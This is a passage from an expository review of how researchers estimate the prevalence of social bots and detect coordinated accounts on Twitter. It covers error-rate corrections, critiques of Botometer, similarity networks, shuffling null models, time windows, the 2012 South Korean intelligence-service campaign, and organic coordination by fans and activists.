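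The correction works only if both error rates are right for the accounts being studied. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* gives this as a condition of using the method. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018), which applies a similar correction to social networks, describes its assumption that the error rate is known as its most important limitation.

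Small errors in these rates have a large effect on the estimated share of bots. In the example, the formula divides by 17.55%, which multiplies an error in the numerator almost sixfold. Suppose a study flags 5.08% of accounts and the recall is still 20%. If the false positive rate among its users is 1%, the true share of bots is about 21%. If it is 4%, the true share is about 7%, and if it is 5.08%, there are no bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results for German politicians imply a false positive rate of about 5.6% and a recall of 10%. Those rates cannot be right for a study that flags 5.08% of accounts, because they would give a negative share of bots.

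Developers of bot detectors often don't publish the error rates needed to estimate prevalence. *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities* cites a precision of 0.957 and a recall of 0.704 for Bot-Hunter. Calculating the false positive rate from these figures also requires the share of bots in the original test. If half the accounts were bots, the rate would be 3.2%, compared with 0.35% if a tenth were.

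Even when researchers measure a false positive rate directly, it can be too uncertain to rule out a prevalence of zero. An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, early in the COVID-19 pandemic found that 1.5% of the people tested were positive. The test had also come back positive for 3 of 371 samples known to be negative (0.8%). With so few samples, the actual false positive rate might have been high enough to account for every positive result in the survey. All but one of the methods that *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) compares gave a confidence interval for prevalence that included zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) likewise found a second peak at zero in the probability distribution for prevalence.

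False positives are harder to correct for in a bot count than in the antibody survey. A laboratory can measure a test's false positive rate on samples taken before the disease existed, which must be negative. Researchers have no comparable set of accounts that tweet about vaccines and are known to be human, and a false positive rate measured on members of Congress doesn't apply to those accounts.

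### Inspecting the flagged accounts

When the error rate is missing, researchers can look at the accounts that a study counted as bots. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil did this for two published studies in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. Most of the researchers they asked were extremely reluctant to share their lists of accounts.

Keller and Klinger found that social bots made up 9.9% of the followers of seven German parties during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil could not get the study's data, so they repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same Botometer threshold of 0.76 and got 51.8%. They saw no reason to think that the number of bots had grown fivefold in 20 months. A new version of Botometer had come out in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference.

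They sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, 109 in all. They examined each one's tweets, conversations, timing and posting software, and found none that met their narrow definition of a social bot, which requires a malicious operator. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. Many others had been inactive for months or years. Seven had posted through a game app or shared links from Instagram, which may have made them look automated.

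The other study, by Dunn and colleagues, covered vaccine tweets. They shared their list of 197,971 supposed bots among 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of the supposed bots, 11 of which no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 were run by people and showed no sign of automation, and five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. Many of the 116 were doctors, scientists or health organisations. At least two had entered the data because they retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that mentioned the sick dog's vaccinations.

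If a random sample of *n* accounts contains no social bots, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. In the vaccine study, up to 2.5% of the flagged accounts, or nearly 5,000, could therefore be social bots. For the party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess was zero. Assuming, as they did, that Botometer does no worse than chance, their sample is compatible with a share of up to about 2.75%, which is still far below 9.9%.

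Their theoretical objection concerns the threshold. Lowering it increases the number of accounts classed as bots, so almost any result is possible. Among the German party followers, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of bots from 51.8% to 67%. Choosing a sensible threshold requires an idea of how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to find out. Some researchers now report results at several thresholds. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), on Brazil's 2018 election, uses 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice. However, this does not help if the detector gives high scores to the wrong accounts.

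### Flaws in the benchmark data

Developers measure bot detectors' error rates on collections of labelled accounts, and those rates transfer badly to other accounts. Hays and colleagues showed why by training a very simple model, a decision tree with at most four yes/no questions, on each of 11 widely used collections. On five of the 11, one or two questions were enough to come within eight percentage points of the best published accuracy, and on three of those five the gap was three points or less.

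The clues that distinguished bots from humans often reflected how researchers had gathered the accounts. In a 2020 collection, a decision tree that used only whether Twitter had verified an account was right 82% of the time, and the best published model was only five percentage points better. The collectors had started from well-known users and followed their connections, and had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In a 2011 collection, an account's creation date was a strong clue because the collectors had spent about eight months catching active spammers, most of them newly created.

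Hays and colleagues then trained larger models, each on nine of ten collections, and tested each model on the tenth. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a model classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. On six of the ten collections, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They did well on three others, but these shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

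So a detector can have an excellent test score and an unknown error rate on other accounts. The share of bots in these collections also can't be used to estimate prevalence, because it depends on which accounts the collectors were looking for. Bots make up 84% of one of the 11 collections and 9% of another. Researchers still occasionally use such figures. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone* (2026) uses labelled data in which 43% of accounts are bots to check its assumptions about who posts on Twitter, though its main results do not depend on them.

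### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues, two of whom worked on Botometer, object to both critiques. They fault Gallwitz and Kreil for using a narrower definition of a bot than Botometer's makers did, but the broader definition changes the results little in either sample. Counting every automated account as a bot raises the precision in the vaccine sample from zero to 4% (5 of 121). Among the German party followers, at least eight of 109 accounts had used some automatic posting, which gives a precision of about 7%.

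They also criticise the treatment of suspended accounts, which Gallwitz and Kreil ignored in one analysis and counted as human in another. Platforms remove malicious bots, so the missing accounts may be the most important ones to classify. If all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample had been malicious bots, they would represent about 16,500 of the flagged accounts. That would undermine the claim that there were no malicious bots, but it would be only 0.3% of the accounts in the study, compared with the 3.9% that the detector flagged.

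Their objection to testing the tool on public figures is stronger. Professional teams often run the accounts of politicians and celebrities, so the results can't show how Botometer treats ordinary users. Gallwitz and Kreil's own figures support this. Botometer classed 47% of members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018 and only 0.4% in May 2019, possibly because its makers had added the accounts to the training data. But the objection also weakens the prevalence studies, because if the error rate varies this much between groups, nobody can assume a rate for the people in a new study.

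Gallwitz and Kreil called social bot research "fundamentally flawed" after examining one detector, and wrote that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues are right that these conclusions went too far. They cite cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified, or independently removed accounts from campaigns that researchers had described. They make a similar complaint about Hays and colleagues, who tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts and not those that look for groups acting together.

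These successes show that detectors can help find malicious accounts, but not that they can count them. If an investigator checks 100 flagged accounts and finds five malicious ones, the detector has been useful despite its 95 mistakes, but publishing 100 as the number of bots would be wrong by a factor of 20.

Cresci and colleagues are in some ways more pessimistic about counting bots than their critics are. They reply to Hays and colleagues that nobody could build a complete and unbiased collection of bots, because bots belong to separate networks, some of which researchers have never discovered. If so, nobody can measure what share of all bots a detector catches, which is one of the two inputs needed to correct a raw count. Besides manual checks, Cresci and colleagues recommend that researchers try several thresholds and share their lists of accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil also ask for the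 lists.

A more direct method is to draw accounts at random and have people inspect them. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of the mask debate in which researchers examined 500 random users and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29, or 5.8%. The sample suggests that bots made up less than about 0.6% of users in that debate. The work is slow. A team in Italy needed 12 people and two weeks to check 1,000 accounts, according to the NZ Herald. The method also depends on people recognising bots, and in the experiment Cresci reported, social media users spotted only 24% of the newer ones. If the reviewers of the 500 accounts had done no better, the upper limit would be about 2.5%, though they probably did better because they read each user's posting history and conversations.

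## Coordination: how shared behaviour between accounts is measured

Even perfect bot detection would have missed the Internet Research Agency's American personas, because people ran them. To find such accounts, researchers look for behaviour that is too similar across accounts to be a coincidence.

Researchers disagree about what kind of similarity counts as coordination. Mannocci and colleagues list ten working definitions in their survey. Some require accounts to act within minutes of each other, some count how often two accounts retweet the same post, and others assume a shared intent, which nobody can observe directly. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, look for a "surprising lack of independence" between accounts.

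This definition leaves out motive and honesty, so fans, activists and paid trolls can all meet it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of accounts from the 2019 British election as coordinated but does not call them inauthentic, because the data could not establish whether they were genuine.

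To judge whether an overlap is surprising, researchers need a null model, which estimates how much independent accounts would overlap. According to Mannocci and colleagues, the field still lacks well-defined null models.

### Building a similarity network

Most methods turn posts into a similarity network of accounts. Pacheco and colleagues first guess what a campaign might do, such as push the same website, and then choose a trace, a type of recorded behaviour that would reveal it. A trace can be the links, hashtags, images or reposts that an account shares, the times at which it posts, or details of its profile. They leave out accounts with little activity, because two people who have each shared one link may match by chance.

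Next comes a table of which account used which item, and how often. Rare items need more weight than popular ones, because it means little that two accounts both used a hashtag that everyone was using. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each count by

weight = ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts. A hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of ln(3) = 1.10, and a link that only two of them shared has a weight of ln(501) = 6.22. Three accounts might then look like this, if each used each of its items once:

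| Account | Hashtag (500 users) | Link X (2 users) | Link Y (2 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 6.22 | 0 |
| B | 1.10 | 6.22 | 0 |
| C | 1.10 | 0 | 6.22 |

The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two accounts' values item by item, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two rows:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts that use the same items in the same proportions. A and B have a similarity of 1. A and C share only the hashtag, so their similarity is 1.10² / (1.10² + 6.22²), or about 0.03. Without the weights, it would be 0.5. Two accounts that shared link X but each used a different popular hashtag would score 0.97.

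A simpler measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of items that both accounts used by the number that at least one of them used. It gives A and C a score of one third because it doesn't account for how rare the items are.

Researchers link each pair of accounts that has some similarity, and use the similarity as the strength of the link. They then delete the weak links and look for groups among the accounts that remain. Pacheco and colleagues use connected components, which are sets of accounts linked directly or through other accounts. Two accounts can therefore end up in the same group without sharing anything, if each is linked to a third.

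### What different traces find

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of trace on Twitter.

| Trace | Topic of the data | What links two accounts | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Accounts that people had checked with Botometer | Using the same username at different times | All |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | Posting the same or nearly the same pictures | Strongest 1% |
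| Hashtags | 2018 U.S. midterm elections | Posting an identical sequence of five or more hashtags in a day | All |
| Reposts | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue group | Retweeting the same tweets | Strongest 0.5% |
| Timing | Cryptocurrencies | Posting in the same half-hour periods | Strongest 0.5% |

The researchers kept every link between accounts that shared a username or hashtag sequence because they considered any such match suspicious. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the username @GullyMN49 within five days. The name had been in the news two years earlier for an offensive tweet about President Obama, and the researchers suspect that someone was trying to keep the persona alive after users reported it. Another six accounts shared seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be collecting political donations from both sides.

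The images revealed three clusters totalling 315 accounts, one supporting the Hong Kong protests and two opposing them. The retweets about the White Helmets also revealed groups on both sides of the argument.

On one day, the largest cluster of accounts posting matching hashtag sequences had 404 members, all tweeting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent a tweet to President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were certainly coordinated and at least partly automated, but they may have belonged to gun-control supporters who had signed up for the app. On the same day, the method linked two accounts advertising an online casino, and two that shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group.

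The timing trace was the least precise. It found groups that seemed to be inflating the price of cryptocurrencies, but also many accounts posting spam and advertisements about other things. The spam was coordinated too, so the method worked as designed, but it could not distinguish the price inflation the researchers were looking for from other coordinated activity.

Pacheco and colleagues could compare coordination with Botometer's bot scores for usernames, images and hashtags. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high bot scores, but for two of these three traces most coordinated accounts looked human.

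### Why a fixed cut-off misleads

Keeping the strongest 0.5% of links returns 500 links from a network of 100,000 whether or not a campaign is present, a flaw similar to that of reporting the share of accounts a bot detector flags. Di Marco and colleagues describe earlier work on the 2019 British election that used a similar cutoff, the top 1% of similarity scores, to identify coordinated accounts. Because of this flaw, Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every cluster by hand.

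A fixed similarity score is no better, because similarity rises with activity. If accounts A and C from the example each used the popular hashtag ten times instead of once, and still shared their different links once each, their similarity would rise from 0.03 to 0.76. The only thing they had in common would still be a hashtag that half of all accounts used.

Silva and colleagues found the same effect in data from a Cuban operation that Twitter had exposed. Two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, but one pair was much less active than the other. A similarity this high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

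The similarity expected by chance between two accounts rises with the number of hashtags they use. As with opinion polls, two large samples from one population resemble each other more closely than two small ones, so two people who each use hundreds of hashtags from the same conversation end up with similar mixtures. In the Cuban data, the similarity expected by chance was about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 each.

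### The shuffling test

To estimate how much similarity chance would produce, Silva and colleagues put the data in two columns, one for the account and one for the hashtag it used, and shuffle only the hashtags. Each account keeps its number of uses and each hashtag keeps its popularity, but the shuffle breaks any link between particular accounts and particular hashtags. Repeating this many times shows how similar two accounts with those activity levels would be if they picked hashtags at random.

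The p-value of a pair is the share of random results at least as similar as the real one, with one added to the top and bottom of the fraction so that it can never be zero:

p = (1 + number of random results at least as similar) / (1 + number of random results)

If 700 of 100,000 random results are at least as similar as the real pair, p is about 0.007. Shuffling the full data 100,000 times would take too long, so the researchers approximate it by drawing items at random from the whole list.

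The test corrects only for activity and popularity. It treats all accounts as choosing from the same pool, although people have different interests. Two gardeners in a political dataset who have never heard of each other will use the same gardening hashtags far more often than they do in the shuffled data. A large campaign can also make its own hashtags popular and so lower their weight. Silva and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that the method ignores when people posted.

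A low p-value for one pair of accounts is weak evidence of coordination, because about 1% of pairs that behaved exactly as in the shuffled data would have a p-value below 0.01. In a sample of roughly 800,000 linked pairs from the Cuban data, fewer than 1% had a p-value that low. Evidence against an account has to come from many pairs or several traces together.

Silva and colleagues therefore ran the test separately on three types of behaviour (retweets, hashtags and links) and combined the results. The variant that did best on average multiplies the three p-values for each pair of accounts, then multiplies the results for all of an account's partners. A pair with a p-value of 0.04 on each type gets 0.000064, so three moderately unusual overlaps count for more than a single one. The types of behaviour and the partners are not independent, so the product is not a valid p-value, but it can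 rank accounts by how suspicious they are.

They tested the ranking on nine operations from the labelled datasets of Seckin and colleagues. The table shows that variant's AUC for each operation and the number of accounts active enough to score.

| Operation | Campaign accounts scored | Control accounts scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
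| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

The mean is about 0.75, but few of the operations were close to it. The method separated the Venezuelan accounts from the controls almost perfectly. In the operation labelled Iran 6, it ranked a random control account as more suspicious than a random campaign account about two-thirds of the time. Reversing the ranking would have worked better there, but an investigator without labels could not have known that.

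The best way to combine the evidence also varied between operations. Scoring accounts by how central they were in the network raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.79 for Iran 4 but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22 for Iran 6.

These figures cover only accounts that had at least ten qualifying posts and had used at least ten different items that other accounts also used. About half of the campaign accounts met this condition, but only 3.5% of the controls did, partly because the datasets contain only one day of posts from each control account. The results therefore don't show how well the method works on the less active half of the campaign accounts, or how many ordinary users it would flag on a whole platform.

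### South Korea's intelligence service, 2012

Twitter's labels are a doubtful standard for judging these methods, since Twitter may have found the accounts by looking for coordination. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) used a better source, the court records of a South Korean case. In 2012, agents of the country's National Intelligence Service posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter to support Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate for president. Days before the election, an opposition politician found one of the agents in an office used for the covert campaign. The agent deleted files, but prosecutors later recovered emails that listed accounts, passwords and the agents responsible for them. The court records named 1,008 usernames belonging to 716 accounts.

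The researchers found 702 of these accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012. The accounts tweeted mostly in office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary users tweeted more. Their activity collapsed on the day the campaign was discovered.

Keller and colleagues linked accounts that posted the same text within one minute of each other (co-tweeting) or retweeted the same tweet within one minute of each other (co-retweeting). The campaign's known accounts had posted about 100,000 original tweets, and about 45,000 of these had text that several of the accounts posted. More than half of the matches occurred within the same second. According to the paper's supplementary material, 1,093 pairs of the campaign's accounts co-tweeted. Random groups of the same size averaged fewer than one such pair, or 2.4 when the researchers considered only political tweets.

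The clusters in these networks largely matched individual agents. The agents met daily to receive tasks, then went to separate internet cafés, where each ran many accounts, sometimes using an application that can post from all of them at once. The strongest links therefore reflect one person repeating a message across accounts, while the agents' shared plan left much fainter traces.

Keller and colleagues explain this behaviour with principal–agent theory, which economists use to study people who hire others but cannot fully observe their work. The agents had to report how many tweets they sent and how many followers they gained. Nobody seems to have rewarded them for inventing believable characters, and copying a message into every account was the quickest way to reach the numbers. Disguising the coordination by writing different versions and spreading them over the day would have taken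 longer. The researchers expect most campaigns that hire people to have the same problem.

A common rule that treats accounts with more than 50 tweets a day as bots would have flagged only 94 of the 702 accounts. To test their own approach, the researchers hid a random fifth of the known accounts and tried to recover them through their links to the rest. Over 20 attempts, they recovered an average of 85% of the hidden accounts.

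### Finding accounts that the court did not list

Keller and colleagues also searched for unlisted campaign accounts and reported 834 likely ones (921 in their introduction). They flagged accounts in the same connected component as a known campaign account, and accounts that took more than half of their retweets from the campaign. The flagged accounts posted at similar hours and used similar political keywords. By the time of the study, fewer than 10% were still active, compared with 40% of a random sample of users.

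This evidence is weaker for the 662 accounts that co-tweeting identified. They all came from one component of 730 accounts, only 68 of which were on the court's list. Unrelated feeds that post the same headlines at the same time would also have joined this component, and frequent words in the flagged accounts' tweets included "journalist" and the datelines of Korean news agencies. Twitter had suspended 18% of the co-tweeting suspects but only 2% of the known accounts, whose owners had deactivated nearly all of them. Some of the suspects may therefore have been ordinary spam or news bots.

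The search also depended on having a list of known campaign accounts to start from. The co-tweet network of everyone in the archive contained 2,001 accounts. About 1,200 were in components without any known campaign account, and the researchers judged these accounts to be bots posting about unrelated subjects or users posting stock phrases such as requests for followers. An investigator without the court records would have had to read the tweets to find out which components were political.

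### Campaigns in other countries

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, applied the same approach to the operations that Twitter had published by February 2021. They focused on the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, including the Korean one. They counted an account as detected if it co-tweeted with another account in the campaign within a minute, or co-retweeted with one at least ten times. On average this detected 74% of a campaign's accounts.

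For six cases, the researchers built comparison groups of ordinary users, matched to the campaign accounts by country and number of tweets. Users in a second set of groups also had to have used the campaign's hashtags at the same time. The rule flagged more than 80% of the Internet Research Agency's accounts aimed at the United States and about 1% of the comparison users. Genuine participants in a German COVID-19 vaccination campaign co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as rarely as random users did.

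The 74% is a recall figure, so it cannot be compared with Silva and colleagues' mean AUC of 0.75. Schoch and colleagues looked for links among accounts they already knew belonged to the same campaign. They also measured false positives in comparison groups the same size as the campaign. In a larger collection, each ordinary user could match more people by accident, so the share of false positives would probably be higher.

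Schoch and colleagues accept that Twitter might have found the campaigns with a similar method, which would make a high detection rate unsurprising. They point out that Twitter released Iranian accounts in batches several months apart, even though accounts in different batches had co-tweeted. A company searching for co-tweets would probably have found them together. This problem doesn't affect the Korean accounts, whose names came from the agents' computers.

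### How long a time window

Researchers who look for simultaneous activity must decide how close in time actions need to be. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes one study that linked accounts if they retweeted a tweet within ten seconds of its publication. Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute periods for cryptocurrency tweets, because shorter periods produced too few matches and daily periods produced too many accidental ones.

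A time window that catches most of one kind of coordinated behaviour can miss most of another. In the Korean campaign, more than 85% of co-tweets occurred within one minute, but only 20% of co-retweets did. Copying a text into several accounts takes seconds, whereas agents could retweet a pundit at any time that day. Keller and colleagues kept the one-minute limit for both because two people who follow the same pundit may well retweet the same post a few hours apart without coordinating.

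In the Korean archive, the set of suspects hardly changed until the time window reached nine or ten minutes, when it began to include many ordinary users. Schoch and colleagues found that windows of up to eight hours still separated campaigns from comparison users. The difference probably arises because the Korean archive contained everyone who tweeted in Korean, so far more people could match by chance than in Schoch and colleagues' small comparison groups.

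A short window also misses campaigns that do not act in bursts. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compares how quickly accounts in different campaigns shared the same links. Accounts from Chinese and Iranian operations that Twitter exposed in 2019 showed little or no coordination at short intervals compared with the baseline. Operations from the same countries exposed in 2020 and 2021 showed more, at levels closer to those of a Russian campaign from 2018.

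Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace the window with a gradual decline. Each time two accounts use the same item, the link between them grows by

e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how quickly the evidence fades. Suppose β is set so that the value halves every five minutes. If only two accounts share a link, and do so seconds apart, their connection grows by almost 1. If they share it ten minutes apart it grows by 0.25, and if an hour apart by about 0.0002. A hashtag that 500 accounts used adds at most 0.002 each time.

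Each type of action has its own β, set to the value that divides the network most cleanly into groups. This requires no labelled accounts, and retweets can fade faster than hashtags if that gives a cleaner division.

### Combining traces

Campaigns differ in what they repeat, so tracking only one kind of shared behaviour can miss a campaign entirely. In the Korean study, only 290 suspected accounts appeared in both the co-tweet and the co-retweet results, fewer than half of the accounts in the co-tweet results. Some accounts mostly copied texts, while others almost only retweeted.

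The simplest ways to combine traces are to add all the links into one network or to link two accounts if any trace connects them. Iannucci and colleagues warn that operators can exploit this by performing many irrelevant actions, which connect their accounts to strangers and hide the real group. The researchers instead keep a separate layer of the network for each trace and search for groups across all layers together.

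One study ranked 20 methods on each of 26 labelled operations. Its main measure, weighted precision, is the share of campaign accounts in the cluster where a typical campaign account ends up. The table gives the average rank of some of the methods. An average of 1 would mean a method was the best on every operation.

| Method | Average rank, weighted precision | Average rank, all six measures |
|---|---|---|
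| Four layers with gradual decline | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Mentions of the same user in a short window | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Same retweet within 60 seconds | 11.08 | 10.56 |
| Same retweet within 30 seconds | 12.77 | 12.58 |
| Same retweet within 10 seconds | 13.65 | 12.87 |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 13.35 | 12.94 |
| Number of shared retweets | 15.35 | 15.04 |

Narrowing the window for retweets from 60 seconds to 10 made the results worse. The hashtag-sequence method of Pacheco and colleagues ranked near the bottom, unsurprisingly, since it requires an exact match of five or more hashtags in order. It was precise in its original setting but misses campaigns that do not post that way. Methods based on counting shared retweets failed to detect the Iranian campaigns.

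The evidence for combining traces is weaker than the top row suggests. A method that used only mentions of other users came a close second on weighted precision and first across all six measures. Weighted precision also ignores campaign accounts that a method doesn't group with any others, because they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, so a method can score well while missing most of a campaign. The combined network tended to split campaigns up. Its best cluster usually contained few wrongly included accounts but only a small part of the operation, and some networks built from a single type of trace were better at capturing a campaign in one cluster.

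Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, describe a similar trade-off on two Twitter datasets. Requiring two accounts to match on every trace leaves only the most tightly coordinated users. Combining all the traces into one network finds more accounts but loses many of the groups that the separate traces reveal. Keeping the traces as separate layers and searching them together preserved nearly all of those groups and revealed others. They also found that it is hard to predict which trace will be most informative. Mentions did well on average across the 26 operations, but an investigator facing a new campaign has no labels to check whether they work there too.

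## Organic coordination: real people who act alike

Methods that measure shared behaviour find accounts that act alike. Investigators usually want to know something further, which is whether those accounts belong to a manipulation campaign. Getting there takes an argument with four steps:

1. People who act independently rarely behave alike.
2. These accounts behave alike.
3. So they are not acting independently.
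4. So they are manipulating the conversation.

Organic coordination is similar or joint activity by real people acting as themselves, whether they planned it openly or it arose without a plan. It can make the argument fail at almost any step. Pantè and colleagues describe the first step as the assumption behind the traditional approach.

### Where the argument breaks

Most pairs of independent accounts will not match by chance, but a large conversation contains a great many pairs. Among 1,000 accounts there are 499,500. If one independent pair in 10,000 matches by chance, about 50 pairs will match. A campaign of ten accounts that all match one another adds 45, so an investigator who collected every matching pair would have more coincidental matches than coordinated ones.

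Breaking news makes coincidental matches far more common. The share button on a news site often fills in the headline and link, so two strangers who press it post identical text. Suppose 600 readers do this at a steady rate over an hour. About 20 others post within a minute of each reader, which makes roughly 6,000 matching pairs under a one-minute rule like the one Keller and colleagues used in the Korean case. Requiring repeated matches on different stories removes most of these pairs, but not those between people who read the same outlet every morning and share what they find there.

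A recommendation algorithm can produce repeated matches between people who have never heard of each other. Suppose a platform shows the same 20 posts to 1,000 users, and each user has a 10% chance of reposting any one of them, whatever the others do. About 500 pairs of users will then have at least three reposts in common. If the platform instead showed each user 20 posts drawn at random from 10,000, there would almost certainly be no such pair. The users choose independently in both cases, but in the first the shared feed links their behaviour. It is therefore correct to conclude in the third step that something connects the accounts, but wrong to conclude that they are connected to each other. Outside researchers can rarely check this explanation, because they don't know which posts each user saw.

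In fan communities, organisers announce a hashtag and a time, and thousands of fans post it within a few minutes to get a singer's name onto the trending list. They are plainly acting together, and many would be proud to say so. Whether they are manipulating anyone depends on other facts. Most post as themselves, but a fan who runs five accounts makes the crowd look bigger than it is, and someone who sees only the trending list may mistake the campaign for spontaneous enthusiasm. Researchers need to test for deception separately, because the posts look just as similar whether or not anyone is being deceived.

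Some activists also give supporters a text to copy, and may publish the template on their own website. The supporters' posts then match word for word, as many of the South Korean agents' posts did.

### Open campaigns and an unclear one in the same data

Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2022), in *A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, found several such groups while looking for something else. They studied the American protests of 2020 against COVID-19 restrictions, the same debate for which Carley's team had published its disputed bot counts. They collected 9.9 million tweets by 3.6 million users by searching for words such as "reopen" and "liberate", and linked accounts that used the same hashtag, link or mention within five minutes of each other. A stricter version required two of these to match in the same tweet, such as a link and a mention.

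The clearest groups were unrelated to the protests. Local accounts of the Australian broadcaster 7News posted identical stories, and twelve of them shared one about ski resorts with the same time stamp. Supporters of a ban on single-use plastics in Mexico entered the data because they used the Spanish word "libérate". They were promoting a Greenpeace Mexico petition that gathered over 275,000 signatures, and two of them sent the same text to the Mexican Senate in the same second. Indian tax inspectors wanted their employer to reopen transfers between regions so that they could live with their families. They also posted identical pleas to the prime minister and other officials in the same second.

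Magelinski and colleagues noticed that a few very well-connected accounts led the Mexican campaign, while the inspectors' network had no such hubs, and they suggest that the inspectors lacked central leadership. The absence of hubs is only weak evidence of this, because one company runs all the 7News accounts and they have no hub either, since every account is linked to every other.

The accounts that did discuss the protests were harder to interpret. The best-connected account in the densest cluster was @FedUpUSA, which described itself as a media outlet. It promoted the protests in Michigan, while the two accounts most closely synchronised with it concentrated on Minnesota and North Carolina. All three pushed hashtags such as #OperationGridlock, but they had no links in common. They also wrote original, coherent posts and answered other users sensibly, which automated accounts of the time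 could hardly do.

These accounts may have belonged to a hidden campaign that gave each member a state to cover, or to three angry people acting independently. Several of the matching tweets date from 15 April 2020, when protesters jammed the streets around the Michigan capitol, and people posting about an event as it happens often use the same hashtags within five minutes of each other. Magelinski and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether accounts are coordinating without knowing about private affiliations or plans, and they do not claim that these users worked together. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research was less careful and used the same network as its example of covert coordination.

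The researchers also worried about who might use such a tool. Police and governments already monitor social media to disrupt protests, and a program that finds people working together would help them identify organisers. Magelinski and colleagues chose a window of minutes partly for this reason, arguing that genuine political organisers are unlikely to act on so short a timescale. Their own results weaken this argument, because the plastics campaigners and the tax inspectors were genuine, had political demands, and posted within seconds of each other.

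### Looking for missing variety

The variety within a group of accounts may separate crowds from campaigns better than the rarity of similar behaviour does. *Measuring coordinated vs. spontaneous activity in online social movements* (François, Barash and Kelly, 2018) proposes that accounts controlled by a few people will vary less than the same number of accounts controlled by separate people. A thousand real supporters of a cause keep different hours, know different people and sometimes talk about unrelated subjects such as football, whereas someone running a thousand accounts has to invent these differences.

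Researchers look for a lack of variety on three dimensions: network (how the accounts are connected and what clusters they form), temporal (how their messages are spread over time) and semantic (the range of subjects they discuss). Readers who share a news alert would show little variety in timing or subject, but they would probably not follow one another. Fans are harder to tell apart from an organised campaign, because they tend to follow one another, post together during a promotional drive and talk about the same singer.

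The researchers applied the framework to #ColumbianChemicals, a hashtag from a 2014 hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant, to the international discussion of #DopingLeaks, which concerned athletes' hacked medical records, and to political conversations in Venezuela. They judged behaviour in all three cases to be anomalous on at least one dimension.

One anomaly out of three is an easy standard to meet. If each dimension wrongly flagged 5% of genuine movements, and the errors were unrelated, about 14% of genuine movements would have at least one anomaly. Three positive results also don't show how often the framework would clear a spontaneous movement. The researchers called the behaviour "fabricated" in the preprint, but in the journal version, *Measuring coordinated versus spontaneous activity in online social movements*, they say more cautiously that the framework detects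 coordination as a behavioural anomaly. The journal wording fits the evidence better, since a fan club's hashtag drive is also an anomaly.

The approach has lasted. In *Always Innovating with the Brightest Minds*, the network-analysis company Graphika lists the framework among its tools for detecting influence campaigns. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) describes another method that combines content, time and network.

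### Comparing campaigns with groups that also coordinate

Many studies test whether their detectors can tell a campaign from a random set of accounts. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) objected that this makes the task too easy, because random accounts have little reason to act together. They used ten campaigns from Twitter's archive and four comparison groups: members of the U.S. Congress, members of the British Parliament, security researchers and random accounts. The politicians and researchers do have reasons to act alike, since politicians promote the same bills and researchers tweet about the same conference.

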